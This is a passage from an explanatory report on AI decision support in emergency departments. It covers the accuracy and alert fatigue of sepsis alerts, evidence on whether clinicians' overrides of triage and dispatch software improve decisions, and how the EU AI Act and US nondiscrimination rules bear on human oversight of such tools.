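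An override can also mean that the physician has already acted. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee physicians at a Pennsylvania hospital about a sepsis alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% said there were so many alerts that they caused fatigue. But among the 67 trainees who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 74.6% said this was because the alert appeared for patients without sepsis, and 68.7% said it was because the alert appeared for patients already on treatment.

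The alert's menu made the second problem worse. Physicians could record that the cause was probably not an infection, but not that the patient was already being treated. Nearly half the trainees who knew about the alert did not know how to suppress it. A physician who had ordered antibiotics an hour earlier might therefore have to dismiss the same warning every time she opened the chart.

The survey received 92 responses from 673 trainees, and only four respondents worked in emergency medicine. Trainees who disliked the alert were probably more likely to reply. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common these complaints are. The missing menu option is still a design fault, regardless of how many people noticed it.

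### Epic's sepsis model in emergency departments

Late alerts were also common in the largest emergency department study of Epic's first sepsis model. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two county departments in Houston in 2023, and the model produced alerts in 7,183 of them. The results depend heavily on how soon sepsis had to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct.

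| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |

The six-hour figures count 1,703 alerts as false even though those patients had sepsis at some other point in their stay. The whole-stay figures count all 2,253 alerts for patients with sepsis as correct, even though half appeared after the illness had begun. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 550 patients in the six-hour window in one place and 1,126 in another. By either measure, most alerts were of little use, since 4,930 of them, more than two-thirds of the total, were for patients who never met the definition of sepsis.

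The model's design may explain some of the late alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. An alert could therefore fire partly because a physician had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers used only predictions made before treatment.

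Simpler tools were not clearly worse. A 2023 study compared Epic's model with basic scores such as SIRS, a set of rules based on temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's model was less timely and missed more cases than the other tools. SIRS would not necessarily cause less alert fatigue, because its broad rules flag many people who are not seriously ill.

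Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs better. The multicenter study compared both versions at four health systems, with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Among the cases it caught, the new version typically reached its threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Every site had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients, so a hospital that skipped this step might get worse results.

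The number of alerts is still a problem. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and by the study's estimate, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis starting within 12 hours. The accuracy figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. In an emergency department, these patients may be among those who most need early recognition.

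Dutta and colleagues found that the new version worked better in emergency departments than on wards or in intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.90 for sepsis within eight hours. Its advantage over clinicians is less certain, because the overall AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis included only scores from before the first lactate test, which physicians often order when they suspect sepsis.

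In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organizations still used the original version and 95 used the new one. Epic's separate model for children found only 36% of cases in eight New York departments, according to TechTarget.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Some research suggests that alerts help despite these faults. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 patients, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would die without alerts, that would mean 81 deaths with them. Patients also received fluids and antibiotics sooner. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, considers the results promising but notes that the studies used different kinds of alerts, introduced other changes alongside them, and defined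 the onset of sepsis differently.

Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial. Before-and-after studies of these alerts have the same weakness as the pediatric sepsis study. In *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system*, for example, a hospital introduced its alert together with standard sets of treatment orders, a staff education campaign, and weekly text messages telling physicians how well they were following the sepsis guidelines. Any of the other measures could have improved care without the alert.

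Alerts can also change which patients staff diagnose with sepsis. Suppose a department records 100 cases a year and 20 of those patients die. After it introduces an alert, staff diagnose another 50 milder cases, two of them fatal. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even if the alert has saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study that reported 44% lower odds of death after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model.

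The best-known favorable results come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health developed. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that TREWS produced nearly 32,000 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38%. The system flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterward, which implies that roughly one alert in four was correct. It showed clinicians which factors had triggered each alert, which the researchers thought might explain the high response rate.

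When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than other flagged patients. Kshatri reports that their adjusted death rate was also 3.3 percentage points lower. Clinicians had confirmed the other patients' alerts later, dismissed them or never answered them. Because both groups had alerts, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the alert itself, and the differences in outcomes may have causes other than how promptly clinicians responded.

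Suppose an alert has no effect on 2,000 patients with sepsis. Half have clear symptoms and an 8% risk of death, and half have vague symptoms and a 16% risk. Clinicians respond promptly to most of the clear cases but few of the vague ones.

| | Prompt response | Late or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain symptoms | 800 patients, 64 deaths | 200 patients, 16 deaths |
| Vague symptoms | 300 patients, 48 deaths | 700 patients, 112 deaths |
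| Overall death rate | 10.2% | 14.2% |

The prompt group's death rate is four points lower even though the alert had no effect. The bias could also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients. The TREWS researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, which should remove part of the bias, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how many nurses were free when the alert appeared.

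A large randomized trial should provide better evidence. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* enrolled 25,668 adults who met the SIRS criteria and were not already getting sepsis treatment. Researchers randomly assigned them to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or alerts to both. The trial mainly tests whether alerts lead to faster treatment. Because its alerts are pop-ups based on simple rules, the results may not apply to TREWS or Epic's models.

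Columbia University completed the trial (NCT06117605) in July 2024, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026. The registry entry for its sister trial on hospital wards lists only the university's protocol from August 2025. The delay is frustrating because the group without alerts would show how quickly staff recognize sepsis on their own.

### Fewer interruptions and better routing

Silencing repeat alerts is the simplest remedy. In the multicenter study of Epic's new model, a simulated rule blocked further alerts for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate, so it would relieve overload more than distrust. A hospital would need an exception for patients who get much worse during the eight hours.

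Hospitals can also make alerts less intrusive. Among the 67 Pennsylvania trainees who found the sepsis tools unhelpful, 40.3% wanted an alert that did not interrupt their work, and 34.3% wanted an option to say the patient was already being treated.

Removing late alerts can make a system appear less accurate. Suppose staff had already recognized sepsis in the 1,126 Houston patients whose alerts appeared after it began. Suppressing those alerts would not have harmed the patients, but it would have lowered the positive predictive value from 31% to 19%, because the whole-stay figures count them as correct. A hospital that judged the change by that figure alone might restore the late alerts.

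Sending alerts to the right person could help too. A third of the trainees who knew about the Pennsylvania alert said nurses also contacted them about it, so they dealt with the same warning twice. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts. But nurse practitioners still accepted fewer than 1%, so sending them the same poor alerts would achieve little.

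Alerts can also go straight to a team whose job is to respond. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The study linked the system to fewer inpatient deaths, though the system also increased the number of calls. An emergency department would need to know whether its team could handle the extra work before copying this approach.

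### Retiring poor alerts

Some alerts are not worth fixing. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the overall override rate fell after irrelevant alerts were removed. This does not prove that fatigue decreased, because the rate can fall even if nobody pays more attention. Suppose clinicians override 95 of 100 alerts of one kind and 60 of 100 of another. Removing the first kind lowers the overall rate from 78% to 60%, even if clinicians treat the second kind as before. To show a benefit, a hospital would need to find that clinicians now respond to more of the remaining correct alerts.

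Retiring an alert still saves time, and clinicians may welcome it. In the Pennsylvania survey, 59 of the 67 critics agreed with a plan to switch off the sepsis alert temporarily. Kshatri recommends that hospitals set a limit on the number of alerts before launch, and pause or adjust the system if it exceeds that limit. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to keep a failing alert just because the hospital has already paid for it.

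### Software that can withhold an alert

Software could address distrust by holding back doubtful alerts. COMPOSER, a sepsis model used at the University of California San Diego, was designed to do this. It marks a patient as indeterminate when the data look too different from the cases used to build it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* reports that COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a basic neural network at an outside emergency department. But its positive predictive value was almost the same, 13.4% compared with 13.0%, so staff would have little more reason to believe any particular alert.

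*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, COMPOSER-LLM. It adds a language model that reads the clinical notes before an alert fires, but only when the patient's risk score is close to the threshold. The model looks for evidence of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. For example, a fast pulse and rapid breathing might raise a patient's score, but the notes might describe a panic attack.

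*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance (2026)* compared the two versions at two emergency departments.

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to July 2024 | August 2024 to March 2025 |
| Alerts | 2,539 | 1,978 |
| Clinician answered "no infection suspected" | 25% to 30% | 18% to 22% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 140 minutes | 112 minutes |

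The fall in "no infection suspected" answers suggests that clinicians found the new alerts more believable. The difference in time to antibiotics could be due to chance. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so clinicians might have accepted some that were convincing but wrong.

Alerts also became more frequent, rising from about 127 a month in the first period, which lasted 20 months, to 247 a month in the second, which lasted eight. Although clinicians rejected a smaller share of them, they would have rejected more each month, roughly 50 instead of 35. Patient numbers or the way the researchers counted alerts may have changed, but these figures do not show that the language model reduced interruptions.

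Software can also help clinicians without interrupting them at the bedside. Clairyon (2026), the company that sells COMPOSER, describes a randomized trial at two emergency departments in which a language model reviewed sepsis care and physicians received feedback soon afterward. Care met the US government's sepsis quality measure in 82.9% of cases with feedback and 70.1% without it. The measure covers treatment steps, and the company's announcement gives no results for deaths. Because feedback comes after the care it describes, it could improve how physicians treat later patients but could not replace an alert.

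## Do clinicians' overrides make decisions better?

Letting clinicians override an algorithm does not guarantee better decisions, because they accept some wrong advice and reject some good advice. In a Swedish trial of ambulance dispatch, staff would have sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient more often if they had always followed the software. In three US emergency departments, however, nurses who usually agreed with a triage tool but sometimes overrode it did better than the tool alone.

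### When overrides raise accuracy

Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient needs a bed immediately. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, *w* the share of those wrong outputs that clinicians override, and *r* the share of right outputs that they override. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a right one always creates an error. Therefore

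accuracy after overrides = (1 − e) + w × e − r × (1 − e).

The algorithm's own accuracy is 1 − e, so overrides help only when

w × e > r × (1 − e).

Suppose 100 of an algorithm's 1,000 outputs are wrong. Clinicians override 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 right ones. This corrects 60 errors but creates 90, leaving 870 correct decisions instead of 900. These clinicians have some skill, since they are six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so clinicians would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one for their overrides to help.

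Overrides improve decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which is harder when the software is more accurate. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, clinicians who catch 60% of its errors can reject up to 6.7% of its correct outputs before their overrides do net harm. At a 2% error rate, that limit falls to 1.2%. Overrides that used to help could therefore make decisions worse after a hospital switches to a more accurate tool, even if clinicians catch errors and reject correct outputs at the same rates as before.

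With five triage levels, a nurse can also replace one wrong level with another, so *w* should include only overrides to the right level.

### When less accurate decisions are safer

The clinicians in this example made decisions less accurate, but they may still have protected patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have emergencies, and the software misses 30 of them and raises 70 false alarms. Two teams each override 60 wrong outputs and 90 right ones.

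The cautious team moves patients up when in doubt. It catches 25 of the missed emergencies and cancels 35 false alarms, but creates 88 new false alarms and two new misses. The other team is short of beds and often moves patients down. It catches only five missed emergencies and cancels 55 false alarms, while creating 70 new false alarms and 20 new misses. The last row of the table counts a missed emergency as 10 times as harmful as a false alarm.

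| | No overrides | Cautious team | Team short of beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 870 | 870 |
| Missed emergencies | 30 | 7 | 45 |
| False alarms | 70 | 123 | 85 |
| Total harm | 370 | 193 | 535 |

Both teams have the same accuracy and override rate, but one roughly halves the harm and the other increases it by almost half. The cautious team's overrides are worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. To judge overrides, a hospital therefore has to compare the harm from the errors clinicians correct with the harm from the errors they create.

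### Nurses using TriageGO

TriageGO, the triage system described earlier, suggests a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), and the nurse can enter a different one. Levin and colleagues write that each hospital gets algorithms specific to its site.

In the Yale-led study mentioned earlier, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), Taylor and colleagues compared visits to three departments before and after nurses began using the tool. Levin and colleagues report how triage levels and length of stay changed.

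| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Critical-care patients identified | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses identified about four more of every 100 patients who needed critical care, while placing a smaller share of all patients at level 1 or 2. If "identified" means placed at one of those levels, nurses did not do this simply by rating more people as urgent. Taylor and colleagues found no change in how often patients who needed emergency surgery were identified.

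The before-and-after design makes it hard to know how much of this the tool caused. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which helps because a wave of COVID-19 would not have fallen at the same point in all three comparisons. But each comparison covered only 180 days on either side of the change. If the first and last departments started on the dates that Levin and colleagues give, May 19 and April 4, the period before the change included winter and the period after included summer in both. Fewer patients with influenza and pneumonia could explain part of the shift toward lower levels. After adjusting for other factors, Levin and colleagues attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

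The study also had industry funding. Levin and colleagues' paper lists three of its eight authors as affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics, including Jeremiah Hinson, who also worked on the original study. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the study, though they don't make the findings wrong. Hospitals have a financial interest too. Levin and colleagues estimate that the changes added $12.6 million to the three departments' operating margin if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. Moving patients to a fast-track area helps a department see more people, so managers might be tempted to discourage nurses from overriding a low triage level.

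### What agreement with the tool can reveal

Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who often agreed with the tool outperformed the tool alone, while those who agreed less did worse. A nurse who usually follows the tool can beat it if her overrides fix more errors than they introduce. For example, a nurse who overrides 30 of 100 wrong outputs and 10 of 900 correct ones agrees with the tool 96% of the time and is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the tool. The clinicians in the earlier example caught twice as many errors but were right only 87% of the time, because they rejected many more correct outputs.

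However, this finding does not prove that nurses would do better if they agreed more, because skilled nurses agree more often with an accurate tool even when it has no influence on them. Suppose a nurse and the tool judge patients separately, make unrelated errors, and choose between two answers. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a nurse who is also right 90% of the time will agree with it in 82% of cases, while a nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree in only 66%.

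Telling the weaker nurse to follow the tool every time would raise her accuracy to the tool's 90%, but it would not teach her to recognize the tool's mistakes, which is how the best nurses outperformed it. She may also disagree more because she works nights or sees patients whose symptoms are harder to interpret. A hospital could test these explanations by checking how accurate each nurse was before it adopted the tool, or by hiding the tool's suggestions for randomly chosen patients.

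### Admission forecasts at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Mount Sinai, seems to suggest that nurses add nothing to a good model. The researchers asked 574 triage nurses to record whether they expected each patient to be admitted, then compared their answers with a model's forecasts for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The preprint covers six hospitals, while Becker's Hospital Review gives seven, based on a later news release.

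The researchers reported the model's results at several thresholds.

| | Accuracy | Share of admissions predicted | Predicted admissions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, 30% threshold | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, 50% threshold | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |

At the 30% threshold, the model did better than the nurses on all three measures. Combining the nurses' answers with the model at the 50% threshold gave an accuracy of 86.2%, slightly lower than the model's 86.7%.

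This was a weak test of what nurses could add. The combined forecast predicted admission only if more than half the votes favored it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, a nurse could overrule the model when it predicted admission, but not when it predicted discharge. At the 50% threshold the model missed 4,986 of 9,123 admissions, so the rule would have ignored nurses where they could contribute most. Accuracy is also an unhelpful measure here, because predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 80.6% of the time.

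The results the study reports for the model alone also depended partly on the nurses' judgment, because the model's inputs included the notes and ESI level from triage. The ESI level was among the model's strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history.

In an older study that Nover and colleagues cite, nurses predicted admission less accurately than a simple score overall, but more accurately when they were confident. The study suggested a better way to combine the two, which was to use the score and let nurses overrule it when they felt certain. Nover and colleagues could not test this because the Mount Sinai nurses could answer only yes or no.

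### Why an admission forecast is not a triage level

A nurse could not decide whom to treat first from an admission forecast alone, even a perfect one. Some patients, like the one with a severe allergic reaction described earlier, need treatment within minutes but go home the same day. An older woman with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted, but she can wait once she has pain relief. Admission can also depend on whether a patient has someone to look after them at home.

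Urgency and admission can diverge widely in Mount Sinai's records. Across all visits, hospitals admitted 64.8% of patients at level 1 (the most urgent), 38.6% at level 2 and 16.0% at level 3, not counting observation stays as admissions. Level 3 is by far the largest group, so it produced more admissions than level 2 (about 158,000 compared with 140,000). Sorting the waiting room by probability of admission would put some stable patients ahead of others who needed immediate help.

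The Mount Sinai result is still useful for planning beds. A wrong admission forecast might leave a bed empty for an hour, whereas a triage level that is too low can delay treatment for a stroke. A hospital could reasonably let software forecast admissions without a nurse's input while keeping nurses in charge of triage.

### The Danish trial of cardiac-arrest alerts

Researchers did not randomly assign clinicians to see the software's advice in either of these studies. The first trial to do so in emergency dispatch was the cardiac-arrest trial described earlier, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which is now mainly of historical interest. Software analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen, Denmark, between September 2018 and December 2019. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the dispatcher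 was randomly assigned to see the alert or not.

The main analysis included only confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. The alerts did not clearly help dispatchers recognize more of these arrests, and they did not speed up recognition. The trial's planners had expected a gain of about 10 percentage points, which was impossible in practice because dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of these arrests.

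Dispatchers who saw alerts still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognized. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%.

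Most alerts were false, so dispatchers were right to be skeptical if accuracy is all that matters. But a missed arrest can do more harm than a false alert, because someone in cardiac arrest can die within minutes without chest compressions. Many people would probably accept 28 unnecessary responses to recognize one more arrest, though they might not if ambulances were scarce and each unnecessary response left another patient waiting.

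The researchers concluded that dispatchers had not followed the alerts enough and had needed better training. But the software was also out of service for a quarter of calls, and dispatchers may have applied what they learned from its alerts to calls without them. Either problem could have made the alerts look less useful than they were.

### A later trial in Sweden

Lee and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one other randomized trial of AI in dispatch. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), staff at two Swedish centers decided which of several low-priority patients should get the next ambulance. In half the situations, chosen at random, software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose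 a different patient.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, according to a standard score that crews measured on arrival. Ties also counted as correct.

| How staff or software chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the software | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
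| Software's choice every time | 72.2% |

The software helped, but the dispatchers' overrides removed part of the benefit. Dispatchers saw the software's advice in 660 situations and chose a different patient from the one it recommended in about 126 of them (19.1%). If they had always followed the advice, they would have made about 26 more correct choices, so harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by about 26.

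Dispatchers also followed the software's choices about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, although the screen showed them which it was. Its choices were correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. If dispatchers had followed every high-confidence choice and used their own judgment for the rest, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as with no overrides.

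These results call for caution. The figures for following the software come from an analysis the researchers added later, and the trial's main result was only just statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could have changed whether it was significant. They also stopped the trial early, at 1,245 situations instead of 1,500, partly so it could go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Danish trial.

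The design also removed many cases in which an override might have helped. Before the software ranked the patients, dispatchers excluded those whose location or conditions at the scene should affect the choice. They might exclude a patient lying outdoors in the cold or one who already had a nurse present. The software did not have this information, so the trial mostly measured overrides in cases where dispatchers had no obvious advantage.

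### When clinicians know something the software does not

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested whether emergency physicians use information that a risk score lacks. They studied patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard formula, uses nine inputs to estimate how likely such a patient is to need hospital treatment.

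The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups, so that patients in the same group had identical values for all nine inputs. Software that uses only those inputs has to treat everyone in a group alike. Physicians hospitalized some patients in a group but not others, and on average, those they hospitalized were more likely to have a serious problem. Physicians must therefore have noticed something that was not among the nine inputs.

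Most of these groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show when a physician's opinion is most valuable. Alur and colleagues then compared patients with the same total score, and physicians' decisions still predicted serious problems at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for admission, where a second opinion could most easily change the patient's care. They also combined patients whom a set of simple models could barely distinguish into seven larger groups. A hospital could use groups like these to decide when to ask a physician and when to rely on the score.

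This is some of the best evidence that clinicians can improve on software, but it does not show that physicians should overrule the score whenever they disagree with it. Physicians had extra information, yet the score did about as well overall. Hospitals may also record more problems among patients they keep than among those they send home, which would make physicians' decisions look more accurate than they were. The score also used only nine inputs. A model that reads triage notes, as Mount Sinai's does, already has some of the information that physicians used here, provided someone wrote it down.

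*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), an earlier paper on the same kind of patients, argues that experts can be worth including even when an algorithm is much more accurate on average, because average accuracy shows which should decide alone but not whether the two would do better together.

Clinicians are most likely to have an advantage over the software when they notice that its data are incomplete or wrong. For example, a daughter may say that her father is never this quiet, or a nurse may find that the recorded blood pressure belongs to another patient. An override is harder to justify when the clinician has the same facts as the software but weighs them differently.

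People also do not always use better information well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. In an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), support that combined information with recommendations improved decisions, but some participants still decided wrongly after receiving correct advice. Recommendations that conflicted with an early decision based on limited information often made participants reconsider it. Disagreement can therefore be a useful reason to examine the patient again, whichever judgment turns out to be correct.

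### Should hospitals limit overrides?

The case for limiting overrides rests mainly on average results. Following the software every time would have worked better in the Swedish trial, and the nurses who disagreed most with TriageGO did worse. As software improves, fewer of its outputs will need correcting, so overriding it at the same rate will do more harm.

Overrides can also introduce bias. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews sentencing research in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes another case in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. Courts differ from emergency departments, but nurses also undertriage Black patients more often, so their overrides could add bias to a fairer tool's decisions.

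A limit on overrides, however, would block good ones along with bad ones. *Man and machine* also reports that some judges outperform the algorithm, much like the nurses who used TriageGO well. A rule based on the average clinician would stop the best clinicians from correcting the software. It would be most dangerous when the software fails in a new way, such as after a faulty update, because the hospital would have set the limit using results from before the failure. Overrides can be an early sign of such a fault, and staff who cannot override may stop reporting problems.

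Limits on overrides would also rest on imperfect records. Prompt treatment can make a patient look overtriaged afterward, so a hospital that judges overrides by later outcomes could ban some of its most useful ones.

The evidence does not support a general limit on overrides in emergency triage. The Swedish patients were all low-priority, and no trial seems to have tested a limit on nurses' triage decisions. A hospital could instead make it harder to lower a triage level than to raise one. Nurses could move a patient up immediately, but would have to ask a colleague to look at the patient before moving one down against the tool's advice. In the example of the two teams, this would add a check on the 20 emergencies that the team short of beds moved down, without delaying the corrections that made the cautious team safer. Moving too many patients up would still increase crowding, so the hospital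 would have to count those overrides as well.

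## Who may overrule the algorithm, and who answers for the outcome?

In an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman on dialysis. Adam Hart, the nurse who was supposed to give them, refused. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) recounts the incident as Hart remembered it a few years later.

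The woman had arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital with dangerously low blood pressure. The software flagged possible sepsis while Hart was still listening to the ambulance report, and the charge nurse told him to take her to a room and start fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

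The details come from Hart alone. The article quotes neither the charge nurse nor the physician, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) also lists the episode but adds no evidence beyond the article. Nobody has reported whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct and the standard treatment wrong for her. Hart believes the fluids could have endangered the woman's life, but this has not been established.

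Hart could object partly because he saw the catheter and knew what it meant. Nurses also have a professional duty to question orders they think will harm a patient. But his refusal could only stop the fluids. The woman still needed treatment for her blood pressure, and a physician who could order it happened to be within earshot. The article mentions no rule that let Hart pause the protocol or call for a second opinion. If the physician had been in another room, Hart would have had to keep defying a senior colleague or give in.

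### What the AI Act asks of the person in charge

European law is meant to ensure, before an algorithm is used, that clinicians can overrule it. Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply to emergency triage software from December 2027, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. A triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient could do some of them much more easily than others.

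| Article 14 | At the triage desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Training can cover known limits, but one nurse sees too few patients to notice a small drop in accuracy |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A course or an on-screen warning can remind her, but may not prevent the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can read a short explanation in seconds, but it omits anything the model never received |
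| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can enter another level in seconds, if her managers accept it |
| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | She can ignore it for one patient, but probably needs a manager to switch it off for everyone |

An override button is the easiest of Article 14's oversight measures for a maker to supply. But a nurse must understand the tool and have time to examine the patient to know when to use it. Article 14 requires these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a maker might argue that a button and a short explanation are enough. A regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if nurses in a realistic test accept most of the tool's dangerous suggestions.

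The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No such rule applies to triage, so one nurse alone can confirm a triage level, even if it sends a stroke patient to the waiting room.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hart had the competence, by his own account, but his authority was doubtful because the charge nurse treated the alert as a reason to overrule him. A European hospital that routinely let this happen would have trouble showing that its nurses had authority over the software.

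"Support" could reasonably include enough staff to check the output, but Article 26 sets no staffing level and leaves hospitals free to organize their own resources. A hospital could train its nurses well and then give each of them so many patients that they can't apply the training.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities. A nurse who can't stop the software alone could therefore start this process by reporting a pattern of errors. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

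Some American nurses have a stronger right through their union contracts. Scientific American reports that the contract at UC Davis Health let Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs. She says leaders could not clearly explain how quickly nurses had to answer its alerts. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided against the sensor because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Discussing a tool before launch can raise problems that nurses would otherwise face during a shift.

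### The federal duty not to discriminate

No federal law gives American clinicians a general right to override software. The closest federal rule on hospitals' use of these tools concerns discrimination. It is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) reproduces. It has three parts:

1. A hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
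2. It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The rule applies to health programs that receive federal money, which now includes Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024), so it covers almost every US emergency department. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the tools it covers include paper flowcharts used for triage, so a hospital cannot avoid the duty by returning to the printed Emergency Severity Index.

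Hospitals have had to comply with the second and third parts since May 1, 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down some provisions of the same regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which concern gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among them and remains in force.

The duty to identify tools covers a lot of emergency software, because most triage models use age. It may also cover a language model that reads psychiatric history, since the regulations count a record of an impairment as a disability. A label such as "frequent visitor" is not a protected characteristic, although it changed the models' choices about as much as psychiatric history did in the UT Southwestern study. A model that uses none of the listed characteristics can still undertriage Black patients through information related to race. The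 general prohibition would apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem.

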